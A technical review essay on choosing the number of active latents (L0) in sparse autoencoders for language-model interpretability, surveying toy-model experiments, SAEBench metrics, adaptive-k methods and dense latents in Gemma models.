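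A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again recovered every feature. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture of features. The trained SAE still had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0, so comparing reconstruction error would favour the wrong dictionary. With L0 at 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

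An experiment that changed L0 during training also suggests that it is safer to set L0 too high than too low. One SAE started at an L0 of 20, which was lowered to 11 over the first 25,000 steps. After another 5,000 steps at 11, it had the correct features. Another SAE started at 2 and rose to 11 on the same schedule, but many of its latents were still wrong at the end. The mixtures that form at a low L0 are good solutions for a low L0, so training settles into them and does not easily leave them. A high L0 creates no comparable pressure to keep wrong latents.

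The damage from too high an L0 seems to vary between toy models, however. The LessWrong post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An L0 of 8, which is 60% too high, broke most of its latents completely, whereas many latents in the later model survived an L0 of 18, which is above the true value of 11 by about the same proportion. Too low an L0 spread the common feature $\mathbf{f}_0$ through all the other latents and did most harm to those for frequent features, while too high an L0 produced no systematic mixing and did most harm to the latents for rare features.

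One result in the same post fits poorly with the idea of a single valid L0. The SAE recovered all 20 features without training at the true L0 of 5. Its loss was the sum of the errors at L0s of 4 and 8, with the error at 8 weighted 20 times as heavily. The error at 8 discouraged mixing, and the error at 4 narrowed down the many solutions that the higher L0 permits. So an SAE may not need the exact L0 if its training penalises errors at values above and below it.

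The correct number also depends on the dictionary's width. *Sparse but Wrong* repeats the 50-feature experiment with only 25 latents. A dictionary of that size does best by learning the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are active on average. The cleanest latents appeared at an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11, but they were still imperfect, because an SAE that is too narrow blends the features it has no room for into its latents. The target is therefore the average number of active features among those that a dictionary of a given width would ideally contain.

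### Detecting mixing without knowing the features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that they could read off the SAE itself. They use the similarity between decoder directions. If two latents should point along unrelated features but both have absorbed some of a third, they point in slightly similar directions. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $M$ latents:

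$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right|$$

When the features are at right angles and latents $i$ and $j$ contain shares $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a common feature, the latents' cosine similarity is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Two latents each with a share of 0.2 have a similarity of 0.04. Random directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2b would have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017, so widespread mixing of this size would be noticeable.

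In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In the narrow dictionary, it was lowest near 7.6. The minimum was still roughly at the true L0 when the researchers put the 50 features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. JumpReLU SAEs gave a similar curve, and their L0 tended to stay close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. It seems that with the right training method, an SAE can reach the true L0 more or less on its own, at least when the features are this simple.

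### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

To apply the measure to language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK dictionaries at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1b. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They also ran more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept from a few latents.

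In both models, decoder similarity was high at low L0, fell as L0 rose, and levelled off at an "elbow" near 200. Sparse probing also performed best near that L0. The Llama curve had a clear minimum and closely resembled the toy models' curves. The Gemma curve had a long, shallow stretch above the elbow, with its minimum somewhere in that range.

In SAEs trained on a billion tokens each at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, decoder similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The two designs behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU had lower decoder similarity and did much better at sparse probing.

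One BatchTopK dictionary at this layer, with an L0 of 750, complicates the case for a correct L0. The researchers plotted the projections of training activations onto the decoder directions. A latent that mixes bits of many features should respond slightly, positively or negatively, to almost any input, so mixing should widen the spread of projections around zero. The spread was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but the plot also had a large hump above 10.

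They suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK applies one cut-off to every latent, so raising L0 might make some latents fire where they should have before and others fire where they shouldn't. JumpReLU can adjust each threshold separately, which would explain why it works better at a high L0. This is a guess, since the paper does not identify the latents in the hump. But if each latent has its own proper threshold, a dictionary can have the correct L0 and still have the wrong latents firing, which is a problem for the main thesis.

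Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at about 200 to 250. They found that most public SAEs with a known L0 on Neuronpedia and SAELens, including many for larger models, were below 100, and they cite this as evidence that most dictionaries in use are too sparse. By that standard, the old rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents and the values of 50 and 100 in several recent releases would be too low, while Anthropic's "fewer than 300" for Claude 3 Sonnet might be about right.

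### From toy models to language models

The claim about public dictionaries depends on applying a result from toy models, where the answer can be checked, to language models, where it can't. The weakest step is how the paper arrives at 200. In the toy models, decoder similarity is lowest at the correct L0. In the Gemma layer 5 sweep, the lowest point lies in a long flat region, and the paper uses the elbow instead, because sparse probing peaks there. The decoder measure is therefore not independent evidence for 200, since the probing results helped decide how to read it.

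A peak in sparse probing can also have other causes. When L0 is low, an SAE leaves out features that are present but weak, and a classifier can't detect a concept from latents that stay at zero. Accuracy would then rise with L0 even if every latent represented a single feature. The probing results show that very sparse dictionaries lose useful information, but not that mixing causes the loss.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the minima are broad. They say decoder similarity is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, than at finding a precise optimum, and they recommend combining it with other tests. They also tried letting the SAE adjust its own L0 during training by following the slope of the measure. This worked very well in toy models but took a lot of tuning in real ones, partly because the slope is so slight near the supposed optimum. They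 think the measure is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled concepts to probe.

The experiments also cover only two small models, at one layer of Llama and three of Gemma. The number of active features could easily vary with depth, or between a model of two billion parameters and one a hundred times larger, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see no reason to expect other layers to behave differently. The catalogue of public SAEs includes many models, layers and widths, so an L0 below 100 is much stronger evidence of a problem for a dictionary of 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b than for the rest.

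The correct number of active latents depends on the dictionary's width, and in a language model it may change a lot as the dictionary widens. Suppose that, beyond the most common features, the $i$-th most common one is active on a share $10/i$ of tokens. Going from 32,768 latents to about a million would then add some 35 active features per token ($10 \ln 32$). If so, Llama Scope's choice of 50 active latents cannot be exactly right for both its 32K and its 128K dictionaries. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* raised the possibility of nearly infinitely many features of ever lower frequency. The reply was that even then there is "hopefully only a small / finite number" active on any given input. The idea of a true L0 depends on this hope, which is reasonable.

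All of this assumes that each feature is a straight direction that is either present or absent. Some concepts seem to lie on circles or other curves, and an SAE may cover a curve with many latents that point in similar directions. That would raise decoder similarity without mixing separate concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such latents in public dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Latents resembled their nearest neighbours much more than random directions would, but few were near-duplicates. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so a hundred near-duplicates would hardly affect the average. Moderate similarity among many related latents could affect it, and this can't be told apart from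 mixing using decoder similarity alone.

The toy models also leave out features that imply other features, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* varies the strength of each feature at random to keep a known problem with such hierarchies out of the experiment. A theoretical paper, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), concludes that hierarchically related features are unstable and do not appear together in an optimal dictionary. If that holds for real SAEs, even the correct L0 would not give the perfect recovery seen in the toy models.

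### Tests from 2026

In the most thorough follow-up to their earlier work, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies, correlations and overlapping directions. Its true L0 is 34. They trained dictionaries with L0 values from 15 to 45. Each dictionary had only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have far fewer latents than the model has features.

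No setting recovered the features nearly as cleanly as in the earlier toy models. The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each latent's firings matched those of its closest feature, and the best design peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the right answers reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but fire more often when those features were absent. The researchers settled on 25 as a good value for most designs. A value below 34 is expected when a dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features, but the correct L0 is now a compromise between missed features and false firings.

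In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs of five designs on the same synthetic data, at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45, and scored them in two ways. One score measures how closely the latents' directions match the true features, and the other, an F1 score, measures how accurately the latents fire. In four of the five designs, the F1 score fell steadily as L0 rose. In the fifth, it peaked at an L0 of around 25 to 30. The direction score rose gently or stayed level across the range. So even with every true feature known, the L0 that gave the best directions did not give the most accurate firing.

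This affects how to interpret the figure of 200 for Gemma. Chanin found that sparse probing follows the score for directions more closely than the score for firings, because a classifier can set its own threshold and ignore a latent's unwanted weak activity. Sparse probing could therefore peak at a higher L0 than the one at which latents fire most accurately. A lower L0 might be better for someone who reads a list of active latents and assumes that each one's feature is present.

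There is less independent evidence, and the clearest result concerns the less controversial half of the thesis, that L0 can be too high. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained dictionaries of 128 latents on a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. With an L1 penalty, the share of well-represented features closely matched by a latent fell from 0.77 at an L0 of 4.4 to 0.15 at 14.7. If the model's sparsity setting of 0.95 has its usual meaning, each feature is absent 95% of the time and only about 1.6 are active on average. In that case, every dictionary in the comparison had an L0 above the true value, so the result doesn't show what happens below it.

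*HiPACE* (2026) looked for mixing in a real model, Pythia-160m, and found little. For each of 50 families of related words, it took the latent that was most often the most active and compared the direction that detects the concept with the direction that rebuilds it. The median cosine similarity was 0.94, which the paper takes as a sign that the latents are clean. But this test would miss the mixing in the two-feature proof, where each latent uses the same direction for both purposes, so the similarity is exactly 1 however badly the latent mixes its features.

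Approximate Feature Activation (AFA) also uses the data to set the number. It assumes that the true features are as close to perpendicular to each other as possible, and on each input it adds latents until their combined size is close to that of the activation. *Sparse but Wrong* mentions that AFA tends to choose a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), for example, a variant called Top-AFA averaged 1,184 active latents, while the other designs had a target of about 380. Both methods try to estimate the correct L0 from the activations, but *Sparse but Wrong* does not compare them experimentally. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether either method measures a property of the language model or mainly reflects its own assumptions.

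## The case that the right number depends on the task

A third view is that the best L0, the number of latents active per token, depends on what the dictionary is used for. Someone who reads lists of active latents may want 30 per token, while someone who replaces a model's activations with reconstructions may want 300.

The main evidence comes from the benchmark *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which scores more than 200 dictionaries on eight measures. The dictionaries have target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They cover seven training methods, including TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and three widths of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They reconstruct activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score shouldn't come from differences in data.

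### What SAEBench measures

Loss recovered is the share of its predictive ability that the model keeps when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. In automated interpretability, a language model writes descriptions of the latents and tests them. Sparse probing covers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. For each question, the researchers find the latent whose average activation differs most between "yes" texts and "no" texts, and train a simple classifier on that latent alone.

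Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on a lopsided set of biographies, in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier picks up on gender as well as profession. The researchers then set the 20 latents most closely tied to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

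$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy without the gender latents, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession.

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. Each class $j$ has its own classifier with accuracy $A_j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy of that classifier after the researchers remove the latents most relevant to class $i$. The score compares the damage to the targeted class with the damage to the others:

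$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. Researchers copy some latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan but still completes a sentence about the language of Parisians with "French". A trained mask selects which latents to copy.

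Absorption measures how often narrower latents activate in place of a general one. The unlearning test forces latents that often activate on biology texts to negative values, then checks whether the model fails questions about dangerous biology while still answering questions on history or geography.

### How the scores change with L0

| Measure | What a good score means | Effect of a higher L0 |
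|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A description predicts when a latent fires | Often worse |
| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the reconstruction | Better |
| RAVEL | One attribute can change without the others | Better, with high scores above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing a concept's latents harms only that concept | Better, with high scores above 400 |
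| Absorption | General latents fire when they should | Better |
| Sparse probing | One latent identifies a known concept | Sometimes best at moderate values |
| Spurious correlation removal | A few latents contain an unwanted concept | Sometimes best at moderate values |
| Unlearning | The model loses one subject and keeps others | No stated trend |

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no L0 is optimal for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, a judgement they made by looking at the curves. They argue that merging the scores into one number would require arbitrary weights, but a compromise range has the same problem because it depends on how much each measure matters. Someone who cares only about separating attributes would choose a value above 400. The range is also just below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose for the same layer of the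 same model.

The best training method also depends on L0. BatchTopK gives the best reconstructions when L0 is below 100, but most methods do about equally well between 100 and 500. Matryoshka dictionaries, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, lead on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0 but often lose that lead above 200. Plain ReLU dictionaries reconstruct worst, yet those with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 have the best single-latent probing scores.

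The researchers did not expect RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation to favour such high values. They suggest that when few latents can fire, each has to combine several concepts, which makes the concepts harder to separate. This resembles the feature mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe.

The RAVEL result may also reflect differences in reconstruction error. In the tests that remove latents, the researchers add back whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so only the chosen latents change. They skip this step in RAVEL because it lowered the scores. A dictionary with a higher L0 therefore has an advantage on RAVEL simply because it reconstructs the activation more accurately. This can't explain the result for targeted probe perturbation, which includes the step.

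### Known concepts and output effects in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues found a similar conflict a year earlier in GPT-2 small, where a larger $k$ worsened the token-pattern descriptions but improved two other measures.

One of these, probe loss, tests whether a dictionary has a latent for each of 61 concepts that the researchers expected a good dictionary to contain, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each concept, they fit a one-variable classifier to every latent in turn and keep the lowest loss:

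$$\min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\left[y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $z_i$ is the latent's pre-activation. A wider dictionary has an advantage because it has more latents to choose from, but this can't explain why a larger $k$ helps at the same width.

This classifier uses pre-activations, which a latent has on every token even when TopK sets its final value to zero, so a small $k$ doesn't hide any information from it. The improvement must come from the encoder's directions, which match known concepts better when training allows more active latents. *SAEBench* uses final values instead, so its probing scores can also fall when a relevant latent narrowly fails to fire.

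Better matching could mean that the extra latents reduce feature mixing. It could also mean that sparse training favours specialised latents. A latent for praise in film reviews, for example, is readable but matches a broad concept like sentiment less well. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Their other measure, ablation sparsity, concerns what a latent does to the model's output. It rests on the hypothesis that if a model's computations are sparse, a natural feature should affect few outputs. The procedure is as follows:

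1. Remove one active latent from the reconstruction at a particular token.
2. Record how much the score of every possible next token changes, at that position and later ones, for 16 positions in total.
3. Subtract the median change at each position, because a shift shared by all tokens has no effect on the probabilities.
4. Join the results into one long vector $\mathbf{v}$ and calculate $(\|\mathbf{v}\|_1/\|\mathbf{v}\|_2)^2$, then divide by the length of the vector.

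If removing a latent changes 100 entries by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the expression in the last step equals 100 before the division, so it is an effective count of affected outputs. It doesn't depend on the overall size of the effect, so latents in a dictionary with a large $k$ don't get better scores merely because each contributes less.

The latents had scores of 10% to 14%, compared with 60% for single dimensions of the residual stream. Larger values of $k$ gave sparser effects. However, GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so even 10% corresponds to about 80,000 of the 804,000 entries, which is too many for anyone to read through. The measure also penalizes legitimate general features, since a latent for French ought to affect thousands of tokens.

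Both trends reversed at $k = 512$, which is two-thirds of the number of activation dimensions and well above the values most people use.

### Letting the number vary by token

If different tasks need different numbers of latents, different tokens might too. The last word of a legal argument plausibly involves more features than the start-of-text marker. Several methods let the number of latents vary from token to token, and they differ mainly in how they set it.

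BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values in a batch. If a latent has value $a$ and a unit-length direction roughly perpendicular to the others, dropping it adds about $a^2$ to the squared error, so BatchTopK assigns latents to the tokens where they reduce the error most. A token gets many latents when many of them are large, which needn't mean that it expresses many concepts.

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that training with BatchTopK amounts to assuming that the number of active latents on each token is drawn independently from a single distribution. But neighbouring tokens share a topic, a language and often a grammatical construction, so their counts are unlikely to be independent.

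Bussmann and colleagues took the wide spread in the number of active features per token as support for their hypothesis that activations contain varying numbers of features. Their comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B also shows that the choice of measure matters. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better at every sparsity they tried, but it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at $k = 16$, the sparsest setting.

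AdaptiveK uses the difficulty of the text. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages for complexity from 0 to 10, taking into account vocabulary, syntax and subject matter, among other things. They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activation on the last token of the passage. For Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. With the predicted complexity rescaled to a number $c$ between 0 and 1, the number of active latents is

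$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c - 0.5)}}$$

where $s$ sets how steeply the number rises. The researchers give a range of 20 to 320 latents, although their example for Pythia-160M runs from 103 on the simplest passages to 394 on the most complex.

The AdaptiveK paper reports that the number of latents rises almost linearly with text complexity, but its formula guarantees that $k$ rises with predicted complexity. The better evidence is that AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at the same L0. Even so, a complexity rating for a whole passage is a poor guide to how many features are active on its last token. The training set was also small, with 250,000 activation vectors compared with the 500 million tokens used for *SAEBench*. A more direct test would fix $k$ at several values and check whether the error levels off at a lower $k$ on simple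 texts than on complex ones.

*SoftSAE* (2026) learns how many latents to use for each input, through a smooth approximation to TopK that lets gradient descent adjust the number. The learned number correlates closely with the complexity of both images and text. Because the method doesn't assume this relationship in advance, the result is stronger evidence that complex inputs need more latents, although the number still reflects what helps reconstruction. The method takes more compute to train, and the switch from smooth to strict selection needs careful handling.

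Top-AFA matches the combined size of the latents to the length of the activation vector. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derive this rule from a perfect reconstruction with directions of length one:

$$\|\mathbf{x}\|^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f_j\, \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

If the directions are perpendicular, the second sum is zero, and the squared values of the latents add up to the squared length of the activation. The method reached a reconstruction error comparable to TopK's with no need to tune $k$.

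The theorem behind the method bounds the second sum by $\varepsilon(M-1)\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two directions. This bound is too loose to be useful. With 24,576 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.035, so the bound is more than 800 times $\|\mathbf{f}\|^2$. The approximation may still be good in practice, since few latents are active and their overlaps can cancel.

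A bigger difficulty is that matching the length doesn't determine how many latents are active. One latent with a value of 10 and 100 latents with values of 1 both give a length of 10. The count depends on how the trained encoder spreads activity across latents, so the average of 1,184 latents in the *ClasSAE* comparison doesn't directly measure how many features the model has active.

These methods give good reason not to use the same number of latents for every token. But the numbers they produce range from tens to over a thousand, depending partly on the model and partly on the criterion each method uses to assign a token more latents.

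### One dictionary for many values of L0

Another approach is to train one dictionary that works at many values of $k$ and let each user choose. Ordinary TopK dictionaries are poorly suited to this. Gao and colleagues found that using slightly more latents than in training reduced the error a little, but using many more increased it substantially. They fixed this by training on a weighted sum of the errors at $k$ and $4k$, $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$. The resulting dictionary improved steadily as they added latents, but was slightly worse at $k$ than one trained only for that value.

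HierarchicalTopK, from *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, extends this to every number of latents up to a maximum $K$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. The experiments used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with $K = 128$. This dictionary explained at least as much variance as TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 latents. Including only every eighth value of $j$ in the loss worked just as well, but including only every 64th made reconstructions from fewer than 128 latents clearly worse. Automated interpretability scores were almost the same at 32 and 128 latents.

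The method assumes that a good long description starts with the same latents as a good short one, which is true if the strongest latents represent the main features and later ones add detail. The assumption fails if the best single latent is a blend, such as "golden retriever on a beach", while the best long description has separate latents for the dog and the setting.

The HierarchicalTopK loss gives equal weight to the error at each number of latents $j$. Errors are largest when $j$ is small, so the smallest values have a strong influence. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument, this should encourage feature mixing. Their toy experiment with two values of L0, by contrast, gave the higher one far more weight. HierarchicalTopK was tested only on a real language model, whose true features are unknown, so the tests can't show whether its latents are mixed.

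Still, the result weakens an assumption behind the dispute, that a dictionary has a single L0. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU dictionary with a weak sparsity penalty and then discarding its smaller activations sometimes works better than training with a stronger penalty. The number of active latents that suits training can therefore differ from the number someone later examines.

### Bad measures or different goals?

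A sceptic could say that the measures disagree because some are inaccurate. If every measure were accurate, they might all give their best scores at the same L0.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both remove 20 latents to test whether concepts are separate, but only targeted probe perturbation favours an L0 above 400. Targeted probe perturbation also gave higher scores to dictionaries for a randomly weighted Pythia-1B than to dictionaries for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing these scores because classifiers for the random model start from a lower accuracy, but the higher scores for an untrained model are still a reason to doubt the metric.

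Other measures have problems too. Sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, and Gao and colleagues called their own probe measure "quite noisy" even with 61 datasets. Measures that rely on labelled concepts also show substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M than in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model representing those concepts more weakly.

Flaws in the dictionaries can also produce misleading results. In the first *SAEBench* post, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported unusually little absorption in ReLU dictionaries. After the team improved its training method, the same design had the most absorption, and they concluded that dead latents had probably caused the earlier result.

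But better measures would not remove all of the disagreement. In Chanin's synthetic tests, where every true feature was known, latents fired most accurately at a lower L0 than the one that gave the best directions. Both scores compared the dictionary with the true features themselves rather than with a proxy, and which score matters more depends on what the dictionary is used for.

For someone describing a text from its list of active latents, accurate firing matters most.

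Someone steering a model chooses a latent and sets its value by hand. Whether the latent would have fired at the right moment no longer matters, but its direction does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the standard way of making such an edit without adding reconstruction error:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + W_{\text{dec}}(\mathbf{f}' - \mathbf{f})$$

Steering changes the activation only through the difference between the new latent values $\mathbf{f}'$ and the old ones $\mathbf{f}$, so whatever the dictionary doesn't reconstruct is left unchanged. A dictionary with a low L0 and poor reconstruction can therefore still steer well, provided that the chosen direction is clean.

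Circuit tracing, which follows a computation from latent to latent, is more sensitive to the choice of L0. Whatever the dictionary leaves out goes into an error term that nobody can interpret, and raising L0 shrinks that term but makes the circuit larger. Tests that remove single latents don't resolve this trade-off because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a second pathway may make a feature look unnecessary even though the model normally uses it.

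Some tasks don't involve reading latents at all. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) examines whether reconstructions preserve enough of a model's behaviour to prove an upper limit on its prediction loss, and sets aside whether the latents are interpretable. The limit counts as informative once it is below the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. For Llama-3-8B, this took about 774,000 text samples with 16 active latents, 61,000 with 32 and only 1,000 with 128. The dictionary's original $k$ was 192, so part of the difficulty at 16 comes from dropping latents the dictionary was trained to use. For this purpose, the only reason to prefer fewer active latents is that they take less compute.

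The best L0 can differ between tasks, but some values may be too low for all of them. A latent that blends French poetry with "minus Harry Potter" is misleading to read, unreliable for steering and confusing in a circuit. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that a low L0 causes such blends, all three uses share a minimum L0 that depends on the language model, and the task only affects which value above it is best. *SAEBench* can't locate that minimum, because a poor score at a low L0 may have causes other than mixing.

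## The case against using the average count as the test

L0 is an average over a whole dictionary, but people read latents one at a time. A dictionary with an L0 of 50 can contain thousands of latents that nobody can explain, while every latent in a dictionary with an L0 of 300 could in principle have an accurate one-line description. On this view, the only way to judge a dictionary, whatever its L0, is to examine its latents.

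This is compatible with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that training at a low L0 produces mixed latents, because the fault would then be in the latents themselves. But mixing is hard to see in a single latent, so someone who accepts their evidence could still treat a very low L0 as a warning sign.

Dense latents fire on more than about 10% of tokens, so they add a lot to L0. People often can't tell what a dense latent responds to by reading the texts on which it fires. These latents may be faults of training, in which case a high L0 partly reflects those faults. But they may instead represent information that the language model encodes at almost every token, in which case a good dictionary needs them and some of its L0 is unavoidable.

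### Whether training creates dense latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK SAE and removed from the activations the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which contains every combination of those latents' directions. They then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

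The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, and longer training didn't change it.

If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared after the old subspace was gone. The experiment therefore shows that dense latents come from a particular part of the activations, but not that this part contains recognisable concepts. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features, and removing the subspace would eliminate those too.

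Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents for a quantity that can go either way. The researchers measured this with a score for each latent $i$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is its encoder direction and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\right]$$

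If two latents are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 small, and in both TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. A pair therefore adds at most 1 to L0, however dense its latents are, and a reader can treat it as one signed quantity.

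### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents do in Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2. They used one dictionary of about 16,000 latents for each layer of the 2B model, and sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests.

| Class | Test for membership | How well explained |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Well |
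| Initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most share a first letter | Well, by effect on the output |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict its firing with a score above 0.75 | Partly |
| Context | Steering changes the topic in the intended direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes | Partly, because the meaning varies between texts |
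| Entropy | More than 20% of its encoder direction lies in the ten directions that affect the output least | Well for one pair, poorly for others |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variation | Poorly |

Position latents are the easiest to accept as real features. A model needs information about how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop, so this information is relevant on every token. The latents for position in a paragraph were unaffected by line breaks that the researchers had inserted only as formatting, which suggests that they track actual paragraphs, which distance from a line break only roughly approximates. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text appear throughout the model.

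Initial-letter latents are easy to explain from their effects rather than from where they fire. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Because these latents concern the next token, the texts that activate them may have nothing obvious in common. In the last layer, 21 initial-letter latents are dense, about a fifth of all dense latents there. The same dictionary also has narrower versions that aren't dense, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that fires on 0.6% of tokens.

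The part-of-speech latents are less clear-cut. In the early layers, whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts when many dense latents fire, with a score of about 0.8. The score is the average of the share of a latent's firings that fall on these words and the share of tokens where it doesn't fire that are other words. Guessing would score 0.5, so a large part of these latents' behaviour remains unexplained.

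The latents that align with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, are more obscure. Usually one pair of opposite latents covers most of that direction, and the researchers couldn't readily interpret it. Changing L0 or the width neither removed these latents nor added many more, so choosing a sparser dictionary doesn't solve the problem, at least for this class.

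#### Controlling the model's confidence

The entropy latents looked meaningless at first. They lie largely in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts, and the tokens they do promote are mostly fragments that the model rarely saw in training. Only 0.4% of the last layer's latents lie substantially in those directions, but three-quarters of them are dense, and those make up 40% of that layer's dense latents.

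A large component in such a direction can still change the output indirectly. Before the model computes its prediction, it divides the activation vector by the vector's size (RMSNorm). The extra component makes the vector longer, so the division shrinks the other components more. This brings the scores of the possible next tokens closer together and makes the prediction less certain, which is usually measured as higher entropy.

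Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the information along each latent's direction and measuring the change in entropy. One pair had a much larger effect than 50 randomly chosen latents, and removing it made the model more certain. The effect shrank substantially when they held the RMSNorm divisor fixed, as expected if the pair works through the division. But some other latents in this class had a negligible effect on entropy and may track something else that nobody has identified.

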